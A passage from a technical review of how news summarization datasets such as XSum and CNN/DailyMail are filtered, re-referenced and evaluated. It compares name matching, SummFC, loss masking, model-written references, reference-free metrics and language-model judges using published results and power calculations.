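The detector's accuracy of 90% is lower than the 92% that a program flagging nothing would have scored on the same sample. The precision and recall imply that the detector caught six of the eight New York Times straplines and wrongly flagged eight other references. On the full training set it flagged 20% of the New York Times references, so more than half of those deletions were probably sound references.

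Keleg and colleagues then trained T5 on the original and the cleaned data and tested each version on both kinds of test set, the comparison that is missing for Multi-News+. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Source | Training data | Original test set | Cleaned test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Original | 13.57 | 12.25 |
| New York Times | Cleaned | 20.83 | 22.39 |
| Time.com | Original | 15.96 | 19.09 |
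| Time.com | Cleaned | 15.87 | 19.12 |
| Both | Original | 19.16 | 20.24 |
| Both | Cleaned | 19.06 | 21.29 |

The paper's main result, a gain of about seven points, comes from the New York Times articles alone. The gain arises partly because the model trained on the original data kept producing the same few summaries, one of which made up 10% of its output. It had learned to write "To the Editor:." and "A day in the life of a Yankees fan." because the newspaper reuses such lines across articles. Some of these lines evidently matched the test references too, since the model's ROUGE-2 score fell from 3.03 to 1.09 when the cleaned test set left those references out.

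The combined results suggest that the problem arose in training and could be fixed in more than one way. The model trained on both sources without cleaning scored 19.16. If it scored about 16 on the Time.com articles, as the other models did, it must have scored about 20.6 on the New York Times articles, almost as high as the model trained on cleaned data. Adding 21,541 Time.com examples apparently helped nearly as much as removing the straplines. Deleting only the repeated references might also have worked, but Keleg and colleagues did not test that.

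On Time.com, where straplines are far more common, cleaning the training data made almost no difference to ROUGE scores. But when Keleg and colleagues read the output, they found that the model trained on cleaned data wrote summaries that were more informative and less likely to end in a question.

### Matching names

The next simplest method looks for names in the summary that are missing from the article. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used a standard program to find the names of people, places, organisations and the like in each reference, then searched the article for them. They deleted every reference sentence with an unmatched name, and dropped the article-summary pair if no sentences were left.

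| Dataset | Names found in the article | Training pairs before | Training pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 96.5% | 287,112 | 286,791 |
| Newsroom | 90.6% | 922,500 | 855,975 |
| XSum | 79.0% | 203,540 | 135,155 |

Unlike the compression rule, this filter removes the most from the dataset with the most faults. It removed only 34% of XSum, though, while hand audits found faults in 55% to 77%. Some of the difference comes from how it matches names. Nan and colleagues accepted a name if the article contained any significant word of it, so that "Obama" would match "Barack Obama". "Katie Archibald" therefore passes when the article contains only "Archibald", and first names that don't appear in the article are among the most common faults in BBC references. The filter also ignores dates, times and numbers, because the same value can be written in many ways, and it cannot detect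 an unsupported claim about people the article names.

BART's summaries contained fewer unsupported names after it was trained on the filtered XSum data. The share of names that also occurred in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4. For one article, the original model wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands drink less coffee than "those in the UK", which the article never mentions. The model trained on the filtered data wrote that the desire for coffee may be in our DNA.

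Nan and colleagues removed only the faulty sentences from a reference summary where possible. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) compared this with deleting the whole article-summary pair. It used a stricter check that also covered dates and numbers, and measured how many of BART's summaries contained at least one unmatched item.

| Cleaning method | CNN/DailyMail pairs | Summaries flagged | XSum pairs | Summaries flagged |
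|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287,113 | 68.1% | 204,045 | 76.9% |
| Delete the sentence | 285,160 | 32.0% | 110,754 | 70.0% |
| Delete the whole pair | 187,465 | 66.7% | 110,745 | 69.3% |

On XSum the two methods are practically the same, because each reference is a single sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, deleting sentences did far better and removed almost no pairs. Some of this advantage may come from length, since a model trained on shorter references will probably write shorter summaries, with fewer names and numbers to get wrong. The checker also seems too strict. It flagged two thirds of BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries, but when Nan and colleagues tested BART on the same dataset, 99.4% of the names in its summaries appeared in the articles.

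### SummFC

A model trained to assess whether an article supports its summary can catch faults that don't involve names. *mFACE* (2022) applied one to XL-Sum in 45 languages and kept the references that the model scored as more than 50% likely to follow from the article. The share that passed ranged from 28% for Punjabi to 69% for Japanese, though some of that variation may reflect how well the model works in each language. For Scottish Gaelic, filtering left 557 of 1,313 training examples, and the paper warns that training on so few may make summaries worse.

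Guo and colleagues combined three scoring models to build SummFC, a filtered version of CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the English part of XL-Sum:

- BERTScore_Art works like BERTScore but compares the summary with the article.
- BARTScore is based on the probability that BART would produce the summary if it were given the article.
- DAE splits the summary into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, and estimates whether the article supports each link. Its score is the average over all the links.

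They chose three models because each has different strengths. On human-labelled summaries from the FRANK benchmark, DAE was best at detecting information that could not be verified from the article, but did poorly on other kinds of error. All three were generally weakest on errors in how one statement relates to another.

For each dataset, Guo and colleagues ranked the pairs by each of three models' scores and kept only the pairs in the top 75% of all three rankings. This kept 53.5% of CNN/DailyMail, 58.0% of XSum and 52.6% of XL-Sum. If the models had agreed completely, 75% would have remained, and if their scores had been unrelated, about 42% (0.75³) would have. The models therefore agreed only moderately about which pairs were worst. Newer measures do not necessarily agree better. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) found correlations between −0.04 and 0.52 among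 four measures of the quality of scientific abstracts.

To test the filter, Guo and colleagues trained BART on the full data, on the SummFC selection and on a random subset of the same size. The random subset helps separate the effect of choosing good pairs from the effect of having fewer pairs. BLANC, in the table, measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the article. Higher scores are better in every column.

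| Dataset | Training data | BERTScore_Art | BARTScore | DAE | BLANC | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Full | 0.9346 | −2.577 | 0.9001 | 0.1593 | 23.77 |
| CNN/DailyMail | SummFC | 0.9364 | −2.600 | 0.9073 | 0.1556 | 23.67 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Random | 0.9332 | −2.662 | 0.9046 | 0.1538 | 22.80 |
| XSum | Full | 0.8944 | −2.452 | 0.4201 | 0.0732 | 21.78 |
| XSum | SummFC | 0.8982 | −2.383 | 0.4473 | 0.0738 | 21.50 |
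| XSum | Random | 0.8973 | −2.386 | 0.4134 | 0.0729 | 20.27 |

On XSum, the SummFC selection scored highest on every metric except ROUGE-2, where it came within 0.3 points of the full data and beat the random subset by 1.2. The XL-Sum results follow the same pattern. On CNN/DailyMail, the full data did better on BARTScore, BLANC and ROUGE-2. Guo and colleagues suggest that the filter had less to remove there, and that BARTScore is biased because its version of BART had been trained on CNN/DailyMail.

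### How far to trust the SummFC results

Three of the five measures are the same models used to select the training data. A system trained on summaries that DAE scores highly will tend to write summaries that also score highly on DAE, including any that do so for the wrong reasons. If DAE consistently fails to detect some kind of error, that error will remain in the training data and go unnoticed when DAE is used to evaluate the system's output.

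The other two measures are not fully independent either. Guo and colleagues tried different cuts on XL-Sum and found that stricter ones raised BLANC and lowered ROUGE-2, so they chose 25% as a compromise. They also removed the test pairs that failed the filter before computing ROUGE-2, because misleading references would distort it. That is reasonable, but the remaining test references resemble SummFC's training references more than the full set, which should favour the SummFC model. That model still scored slightly below the one trained on all the data.

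The random subset raises another doubt. On XSum, it achieved about three quarters of SummFC's improvement in BERTScore_Art and nearly all of its improvement in BARTScore, although it presumably contained the same proportion of faulty references as the full data. Guo and colleagues take this as further evidence that too much erroneous data does harm. The improvement could also be because a model trained on fewer examples of XSum's style stays closer to the article's wording, which raises both scores. SummFC's selection does clearly better than the random subset only on DAE, which was part of the filter.

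*Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation* (2024) also tested SummFC, and reports that BART improved on most automatic scores after training on SummFC's selection and improved more with a filter that combined other measures. Neither group's automatic scores can show whether readers would notice the improvement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rated their summaries and that only human evaluation could give a complete picture. Having raters blindly compare the three models' output on fifty to a hundred articles would have been a much better test than five automatic scores. Failing that, they could have filtered with two of the models and evaluated with the third.

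The fixed cut is a problem of its own. Deleting the bottom quarter of each ranking removes between 25% and 75% of any dataset, however good or bad it is. SummFC deleted 46% of CNN/DailyMail and 42% of XSum, so it took slightly more from the dataset in which hand audits found far fewer faults. The audits' figures show how badly this fits:

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pairs, according to hand audits | 18% to 25% | 55% to 77% |
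| Pairs deleted by SummFC | 46% | 42% |
| Best case for the filter | 46% to 61% of deletions were sound pairs | 22% to 60% of the pairs kept are faulty |

The last row assumes that the filter ranked the pairs perfectly, catching every faulty pair in CNN/DailyMail and deleting no sound ones from XSum. A real filter does worse. Guo and colleagues' own scores showed that CNN/DailyMail was much more faithful than XSum, so a single threshold for all three datasets would at least have removed more pairs from XSum. A better way to set the threshold is to label a few hundred pairs by hand and choose the score below which most pairs are faulty.

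### Filters that favour copied summaries

A reference that copies a sentence from the article will get a near-perfect BERTScore_Art, because every word has an exact match, and it should also score highly on BARTScore and DAE. A good paraphrase usually scores lower on all three, so a filter that removes low-scoring references will remove some sound ones because the editor reworded the story. When comparing datasets, Guo and colleagues attribute CNN/DailyMail's high scores to how much its summaries copy. Within each dataset, they checked that the filter did not favour shorter references, but they do not report whether it favoured copied ones.

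Some filters explicitly favour summaries that reuse the article's words. *GreekBART* (2023) found that many summaries in its Greek news dataset read like introductions, and removed the 10% of articles whose summaries had the largest share of words not found in the article. This probably removed many unsupported names, along with the most thoroughly reworded summaries. PMIndiaSum instead excludes summaries that copy the article's opening, and Urlana and colleagues limit both copying and new wording.

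The bias matters in a test set because copied references are easier to match, as Lead-3's scores on Newsroom show. A filter that leaves a larger share of copied references would raise the scores of systems that copy, and might move them up the ranking without any change in their summaries. Anyone who filters a test set can easily check for this by computing coverage, density and the Lead-3 score before and after. If they rise sharply, one remedy is to group the references by density and filter within each group.

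The filter may also remove long articles more often than short ones. The average XSum article has 405 words in SummFC and 430 in the full training set, and the CNN/DailyMail average fell from 788 to 726. The scoring models can read only a limited amount of text, so they may have rejected some summaries whose supporting evidence came late in a long article.

### Ignoring unsupported words in training

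Deleting an XSum pair because of one unsupported name also loses the 20 or so other words of the reference, most of which may be fine. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, kept the pair and ignored the unsupported words. A summariser normally learns by adjusting itself to make each word of the reference more probable, given the article and the words before it. Goyal and Durrett trained it to maximise

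Σ Mᵢ × log p(wᵢ | article, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th word of the reference, and Mᵢ is 1 if the article supports that word and 0 if it does not. A word with Mᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the model gets no reward for learning to produce it.

DAE identified the words to ignore, after being trained on 2,000 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported spans. Models trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names, were only 51% to 54% accurate on real XSum summaries, little better than chance, while DAE trained on the human labels reached 79%. It found 84% of the unsupported words, and 62% of the words it flagged were unsupported. On CNN/DailyMail, DAE trained on the XSum labels was only 56% accurate.

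Goyal and Durrett compared this method, called masking, with ordinary training and with loss truncation, which skips the training examples the model predicts least well. Seven crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 summaries per system was factual.

| Training method | Words that DAE judged unsupported | Judged factual by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 39.1% |
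| Masking | 23.7% | 46.5% |

The middle column has the same weakness as SummFC's results, because DAE both selected the words to ignore and scored the output. The last column avoids this weakness because it reports human judgements, and its articles come from the original, unfiltered test set. Fifty articles is a small sample for a gain of nine points, but this is better evidence than any automatic score in the SummFC experiments. People still judged more than half of the summaries unfactual.

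Loss truncation did little because faulty references are not much harder to predict than sound ones. Flores and Cohan measured the average loss (how badly the model predicts a reference) after one round of training on XSum. It was 0.049 for references with unsupported items and 0.043 for the rest. The two groups overlap so much that no cut-off separates them.

Guo and colleagues prefer deletion to masking because a masked word still affects the words around it. If "Katie" is masked in "Katie Archibald won", the model is not trained to write "Katie", but it is still trained to write "Archibald" after "Katie", a sequence that should not arise in its own summaries. The objection is plausible, but they did not test the two methods against each other.

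### Rewriting references

Deleting faulty references leaves too little data when nearly all of them are faulty. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis on summarising patients' hospital stays, almost every reference contains something that the records do not support. An earlier paper from the same project, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), therefore presents a model trained to rewrite the unsupported sentences.

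Nobody has examples of faulty sentences paired with corrected ones, so the researchers made their own. They took sentences that the records did support, used one model to corrupt each of them in several ways, and trained another to turn the corrupted versions back into supported ones. They then ran this second model on the sentences that really were unsupported. It was meant to keep what was right, remove what was wrong and, where the sentence would otherwise become too short, add relevant facts from the records.

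XSum's fault rate is high enough to make rewriting faulty references attractive for news. For example, a rewritten reference about Archibald could keep her victory and leave out the mention of Paris. Rewritten references used for training would only need to be better than the originals. In a test set, however, the rewriting model's output would become the standard for a right answer, and systems that phrase things similarly could score higher for that reason alone. The model can also introduce new errors, so people would have to check each rewritten test reference against its article.

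### Cleaning training data and cleaning test data

People clean training data to get a better summariser, so a cleaning method should be judged by the resulting summaries and does not have to be accurate about every pair. More than a third of the words that masking ignored were actually supported, yet the summaries still improved. The main drawback of cleaning is lost data, which is why SummFC had to be compared with the full training set and not only with a random subset.

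Filtering improves a test set if the filtered set ranks systems more nearly as readers do. A rise or fall in scores is not evidence of this, because deleting hard references will raise almost any system's score. On Time.com, filtering the test set raised ROUGE-1 by about three points for both versions of T5 and left the gap between them unchanged. None of the filtering experiments described here ranked a range of systems before and after filtering and compared both rankings with people's judgements. SummEval's ratings of 16 systems would make this possible for CNN/DailyMail, although filtering its 100 articles would leave a small sample.

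Cleaning the training data can also appear to make a model worse if the test set has not been filtered. Cao and colleagues divided XSum's training pairs into about 50,000 clean pairs and 150,000 possibly noisy ones, then mixed them in different proportions while keeping the total the same. As the share of noisy pairs rose, the model's summaries contained fewer true names and other entities, but their ROUGE scores tended to rise. Nan and colleagues tested on filtered references to avoid counting an invented name as correct.

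A test set is also much smaller than a training set, so people could feasibly check the pairs a filter deletes. Nan and colleagues' filter removed a few thousand of XSum's 11,299 test pairs and left 7,574, enough for most comparisons. Researchers sometimes filter only for evaluation. *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) did so with Gazeta, a Russian news dataset, to ensure that a model could infer everything in each reference from the article.

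### Filtering with newer language models

General-purpose language models can now judge whether a source supports a summary without special training, but the early ones were unreliable. Flores and Cohan used GPT-4 to check reference summaries of medical reviews and found that it sometimes missed unsupported dates, which a simple search would have caught.

*Averaging Bias* offers a more encouraging result from 2026, although its aim was to study human labels, not to clean a dataset. Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged each sentence of a summary separately. One of the benchmarks, HaluEval, uses CNN/DailyMail references. Of the summaries that HaluEval labels faithful, 14% were flagged by all five models. A person checked 27 of the sentences on which the models agreed, and the models were right about 24 (89%, 95% confidence interval roughly 71% to 98%). Many of the faults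 were website boilerplate and navigation text.

This procedure differs from SummFC in two ways that should help. SummFC deletes a pair when any one of its three models ranks it low, so each model adds its own false alarms. This procedure requires all five models to flag a fault, which removes most false alarms but misses more faults. That is consistent with its rate of 14%, where people found 18% to 25%. Its models also classify each sentence instead of ranking pairs, so the share they flag can vary with the data, and it ranged from 2% to 40% across the four benchmarks.

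Newer work also applies the idea of masking to model-written summaries. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages in nearly 112,000 generated summaries for use in training. These summaries were often more faithful than the references they replaced. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote unfaithful summaries for 25% of XSum articles, less than half the rate people have found in the BBC opening sentences that XSum uses as references. A one-billion-parameter version, however, wrote them for 70%.

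Other researchers build the filter into a new dataset. *BLooP* reports scores on CCSum, a news collection from 2024, alongside CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News, in the expectation that CCSum will give a more accurate picture. CCSum pairs each article with the first sentence of a similar article from a different publisher, then filters the pairs heavily to remove errors. The article therefore keeps its own opening, which avoids the fault built into XSum. However, two reports of one event rarely contain quite the same facts, so the quality of the references depends on the filter. Copyright prevents the creators from publishing the articles openly, which makes the filter hard for others to check.

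## Writing new references or scoring without them

Filtering can only keep or delete summaries that a newsroom published. Researchers who don't trust those summaries can have people or a language model write new references, or they can compare each system's summary with the article instead of a reference.

### The price of new human references

Zhang and colleagues' freelance writers earned $4 and took 12 to 15 minutes per summary. The table applies these rates to full test sets and to samples.

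| Articles | One new reference each | Five each | Writing time for one each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail test set (11,490) | $45,960 | $229,800 | 2,300 to 2,900 hours |
| XSum test set (11,334) | $45,336 | $226,680 | 2,300 to 2,800 hours |
| Sample of 500 | $2,000 | $10,000 | 100 to 125 hours |
| Sample of 100 | $400 | $2,000 | 20 to 25 hours |

Recruiting writers and checking their work would add to these sums. Zhang and colleagues' most productive writer summarised 100 articles. If every writer did as many, one new reference for every CNN/DailyMail test article would take 115 writers. Multi-News would cost more per item because its inputs and summaries are much longer.

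Researchers who pay for new references get text that somebody wrote as a summary, and readers rated the freelancers' summaries far above the stored references. Researchers can also score any number of systems against a reference they have paid for once, whereas they have to pay for human ratings again whenever a new system appears.

New references still reflect one idea of what a summary is for. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, had annotators rank three models' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Annotators ranked StableLM, an open model, above GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons on overall preference, but in 76% when asked which summary best captured the main details. Systems may therefore rank differently against references written for a newsletter than against references written for someone who monitors world events,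 so the writers' instructions should state the summary's purpose.

### What a small sample can detect

The usual compromise is to pay people to write references for a small sample of articles. Zhang and colleagues' new references cover 100 articles, as do the crowd-written ones in SummEval.

A small sample reduces statistical power, which is the probability that a test will detect a real difference between two systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) measured power on CNN/DailyMail in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They split each stored reference into short facts, about 11 per article, and crowdworkers marked which facts each system's summary contained. When two systems were 1 to 2 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, 100 articles gave a power of about 0.20 and 500 gave about 0.50. Samples of 50 to 100 articles reached the usual target of 0.80 only when the gap was above 5 points. Power is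 low in small samples because which system does better varies a good deal from article to article. The same would be true of ROUGE scores against new references, though the figures would differ somewhat.

Asking readers to rate the summaries directly does not avoid the problem. Gehrmann and colleagues report that the median human evaluation covers 100 texts, too few to detect small differences. *SummEval*'s expert ratings allow a rough estimate of how many would be enough. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) puts the variance in true quality between summaries at 0.655 on the five-point scale. For a power of 0.80, the number of summaries needed from each system is then about

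n = 2 × 0.655 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the true difference between the systems' average ratings. That gives about 40 summaries for a difference of half a point, 260 for 0.2 points and 1,030 for 0.1 points, even if the raters never make a mistake. Having both systems summarise the same articles would lower these numbers.

Shaib and colleagues are more optimistic. They drew 1,000 smaller sets from the 100 articles their annotators had rated, and no set of 50 reversed the preference between any two models. This seems doubtful for StableLM and FlanT5. StableLM won only 54% of their comparisons, and random sets of 50 articles should reverse so narrow a lead fairly often. Fifty articles are probably enough to detect a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and StableLM, but two versions of the same system will rarely differ that much.

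Someone with a fixed budget also has to choose between more articles and more references per article. Suppose the budget pays for B references, with k per article, and the scorer averages over the references. If σₐ² is the variance of the gap between two systems from article to article, and σᵣ² is the variance that comes from the choice of reference, the variance of the average gap is

(σₐ² + σᵣ² ÷ k) ÷ (B ÷ k) = (kσₐ² + σᵣ²) ÷ B

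This is smallest when k is 1, so one reference for each of 500 articles separates systems better than five references for each of 100, at the same price. Five references per article make sense when articles are scarce, for instance because only 100 have human ratings.

### Highlights instead of summaries

People can also mark what matters in an article instead of writing a reference summary. In *HIGHRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019), several crowdworkers highlight the important words of an XSum article, up to a limit that matches the length of a summary. Other crowdworkers then see the article as a heat map, with darker colours where more people highlighted. They rate a system's summary from 1 to 100 on whether it contains all the important information and on whether it contains only important information.

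A variant of ROUGE uses the same highlights to give each word of the article a weight equal to the share of people who highlighted it, with less influence for people who marked only a few words. If six of ten people highlight a name and all use their full allowance, the name has a weight of 0.6, and including it raises a summary's score more than including a word nobody marked.

Hardy and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another more when they saw the highlights than when they saw the plain article. The highlights can't contain anything the article lacks. They also preserve differences of opinion that a single reference would hide, which matters because Kryściński and colleagues showed that people often disagree about which sentences are important. But researchers still need human raters for each new system, unless they use the ROUGE variant, which again counts matching words.

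### References written by a language model

A language model can write hundreds of references in a few hours. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two open models, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Llama-2-70B-Chat, each write a two-sentence reference for every article. The articles were 500 each from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Newsroom, and 500 that the BBC published in early 2024. The researchers then ranked 19 small language models by average BERTScore against the two sets of references.

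To check whether the new references were better than the old ones, they used summaries that people had already rated, from Zhang and colleagues' study and SummEval. The table shows Kendall's tau between the metric's ranking of systems and the raters' ranking.

| Ratings | ROUGE-L: original | Qwen | Llama | BERTScore: original | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
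| Relevance, XSum | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Relevance, SummEval | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Coherence, CNN/DailyMail | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Coherence, XSum | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coherence, SummEval | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Agreement on relevance rose everywhere, and most on XSum, where ROUGE-L put 50 of the 136 pairs of systems in the wrong order with the original references and 20 with Qwen's. Agreement on coherence also rose on the CNN/DailyMail articles but fell on XSum, where the number of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 22 to 34 with Qwen's references and to 43 with Llama's. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, since XSum's original references are strongest in coherence.

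The table has no row for faithfulness, the quality that XSum's references harm most. Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness separately with a program that compares each summary with its article, so their results don't show whether model-written references would have fixed the problem.

### Systems that write like the reference model

The main danger of model-written references is that systems score higher for resembling the model that wrote them. Xu and colleagues averaged over two reference models partly for this reason. In their published scores on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, the choice of reference model decided which of the two best small models came first. Phi-3-Mini beat Llama-3.2-3B against Qwen's references and lost to it against Llama's. Google's Gemma gained more from the switch to Llama's references than either of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 models did, so similarity within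 a model family may not fully explain the reversal.

References written by a model also limit how much quality a score can measure. When Xu and colleagues compared small models with larger ones using only Llama-2's references, Qwen2-72B scored 73.8 and Llama-3.2-3B, less than a twentieth of its size, scored 75.0. They conclude that the best small models can match large ones. But a system that summarises better than Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, loses points wherever its summary differs from Llama's, so the scores would look much the same whether the large model was equal to the small one or better. On 20 articles, six annotators ranked five of the small models in the same order as BERTScore, but they did not rank the large models.

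References from several model families reduce but do not remove this problem, because the families write in similar ways. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested five models from different companies, and all used a less varied vocabulary than people did and followed the order of the source more closely. Casola and colleagues warn in *References Matter* that model-written references vary less than human ones and could bias a benchmark.

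Before adopting such references, a researcher should at least score every system separately against each reference model's summaries. If two systems change order depending on the reference model, the difference between them is too small to report. The researcher should preferably exclude systems from a reference model's own family when scoring against that model's summaries.

### Rewording the stored reference

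Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, kept the original reference and had GPT-3.5 reword it ten times, each with a different instruction, such as changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or writing less formally. They scored each system's summary against all 11 versions and kept the best score.

Tang and colleagues open with an example from translation. The reference is "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved", and a system's good translation begins "My favorite fruit is apple". The translation scores 0.014 on BLEU against the reference alone and 0.251 when three rewordings of the reference are added. On SummEval, adding reworded references improved agreement between the metrics and human ratings of individual summaries on almost every quality, though they show the size of the gains only in a plot.

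This solves the problem of paraphrases getting no credit. It doesn't correct bad content, because the model has to keep the reference's meaning, which it did 94.6% of the time according to another GPT-3.5 model. Ten rewordings of "Katie Archibald won omnium gold in Paris" would all include the city, which the article never mentions, and ten rewordings of "Bachelorette spoiler alert" would still contain no information about the story. The method therefore suits references whose content someone has already checked.

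*Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) describes a related method, in which language models generate several references and a filter keeps the most varied. It also reports that the resulting scores agree better with human judgements.

### A score computed from the article alone

*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference-free metric that doesn't use a neural network. It gives a higher score to summaries that contain the article's most distinctive pieces of text.

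The program first cuts the article into short tokens and lists every sequence of three. Each sequence gets a tf-idf score, which is high if the sequence is frequent in this article and rare in the rest of the collection. The program ranks the sequences by that score and gives each a weight:

weight = tanh(w ÷ r)

Here w is the tf-idf score and r is the rank. The function tanh keeps the weight below 1, and dividing by the rank makes it fall quickly. A sequence with a tf-idf score of 2 would have a weight of 0.96 in first place, 0.20 in tenth and 0.02 in hundredth. The summary's score is

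α × (total weight of the sequences in the summary) ÷ (total weight of the sequences in the article)

Without α, copying the whole article would give the best score. The penalty is

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(20L − 10))

where L is the summary's length divided by the article's. It is 0.5 for a summary half as long as the article and almost zero for a full copy. For ordinary news summaries it hardly matters. The average CNN/DailyMail reference is 7% as long as its article, and a summary four times that length would lose only about 1% to the penalty while collecting many more sequences. The metric's results show this weakness. On SummEval, its scores for individual summaries correlate at 0.32 with their length and at 0.24 with experts' ratings of relevance.

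The table gives system-level Spearman correlations with human ratings of relevance. These compare two rankings on the same scale as Kendall's tau but are usually higher. The language-model judge is Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Metric | News (SummEval) | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Gigant and colleagues' metric | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
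| Their metric with ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Language-model judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Judge with ROUGE-1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On news, the metric does slightly better than ROUGE-1, and combining the two works better than using either alone. These figures probably overstate the metric's performance somewhat, because Gigant and colleagues chose its settings partly based on correlations on the same datasets. The collections of papers and reports are also small, with 18 documents each.

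To test how robust the metric is to bad references, they replaced a growing share of the references with three random sentences from the source and recalculated the correlations. ROUGE-1's correlations got worse. Their own metric does not use references, so its correlations could not change, and combining it with ROUGE-1 gave a more robust score than ROUGE-1 alone. They repeated the test using the first three sentences of each source, and again using the last three.

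These replacements are not much like the faults in news references. They are sentences from the source, so they are always faithful, whereas the typical fault in XSum is a fact from outside the source. On CNN/DailyMail, replacing the highlights with the first three sentences might even improve the references, since readers in two studies preferred Lead-3. The experiment shows that the mixture is robust to references with badly chosen content, but it has not been tested on references with unsupported content.

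The metric also does not detect unsupported content. Its correlation with the experts' consistency ratings on SummEval is 0.03. Gigant and colleagues admit that simply copying the highest-weighted passages would also earn a very high score, so the metric has to be reported alongside measures of faithfulness and fluency.

### Two ways to use a language model as a judge

A judge is a language model that assesses a summary against the article. In direct scoring, it gives the summary a number for each quality. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) scores CNN/DailyMail summaries this way, from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Under its instructions, a faithfulness score of 5 means no unsupported claims, 4 means minor unsupported details that leave the main facts intact, and 2 means several unsupported claims about key details such as who did what. A summary with a coverage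 score of 4 can miss at most one major point.

Checking claim by claim takes longer but leaves a record that a person can inspect. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 first rewrites a news summary as a list of sentences that each make sense alone, with pronouns replaced by names. It then labels each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable. An annotator found 204 of 206 rewritten sentences accurate. The model's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labelled 269 of those sentences agreed on only 87%, so the model's disagreements with the human labels may be due as much to uncertainty about which label applies as to mistakes by the model.

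The two methods complement each other. A single faithfulness score doesn't show which statement was wrong. Every claim in a summary can be correct even if the summary omits the main event, so claim checking needs a separate measure of coverage.

Smaller judges make more mistakes. In the sentence-by-sentence check in *Averaging Bias*, Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. In a three-sentence summary, an error rate of 10% means a 27% chance that at least one label is wrong.

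Averages over many summaries are more forgiving. If a share p of a system's sentences is supported and the judge mislabels a share ε of both kinds, the measured share is

ε + p(1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.1, systems whose true rates are 95% and 90% would score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the ranking is still correct. The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on every system. A judge that misreads paraphrases more often than copied sentences would penalise the more abstractive system.

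### Agreement between judges and people

How well automatic judges match human opinion depends on the judge, the dataset and the people. Shaib and colleagues compared automatic methods with their annotators on 36 comparisons between models, across three news datasets and four ways of asking the question. GPT-4, given the annotators' instructions, picked the same winner as the annotators in 78% of the comparisons, as did ROUGE-1. The figure was 56% for BERTScore and 44% for G-Eval, in which a language model assigns scores. With 36 comparisons, the margins of error are 14 to 16 percentage points, and in some comparisons GPT-4 was judging its own summaries.

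The newer judges that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested agreed with the majority of raters on 72% to 84% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being assessed, but most of the texts were not news.

Some judges also give different verdicts when run again on the same summary. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on SummaC, a collection of summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness. Llama 3.1 averaged 59.1% balanced accuracy per run, where guessing would give 50%, and taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised this to 61.4%. Results varied greatly between the datasets in the collection, though newer and larger models generally did better.

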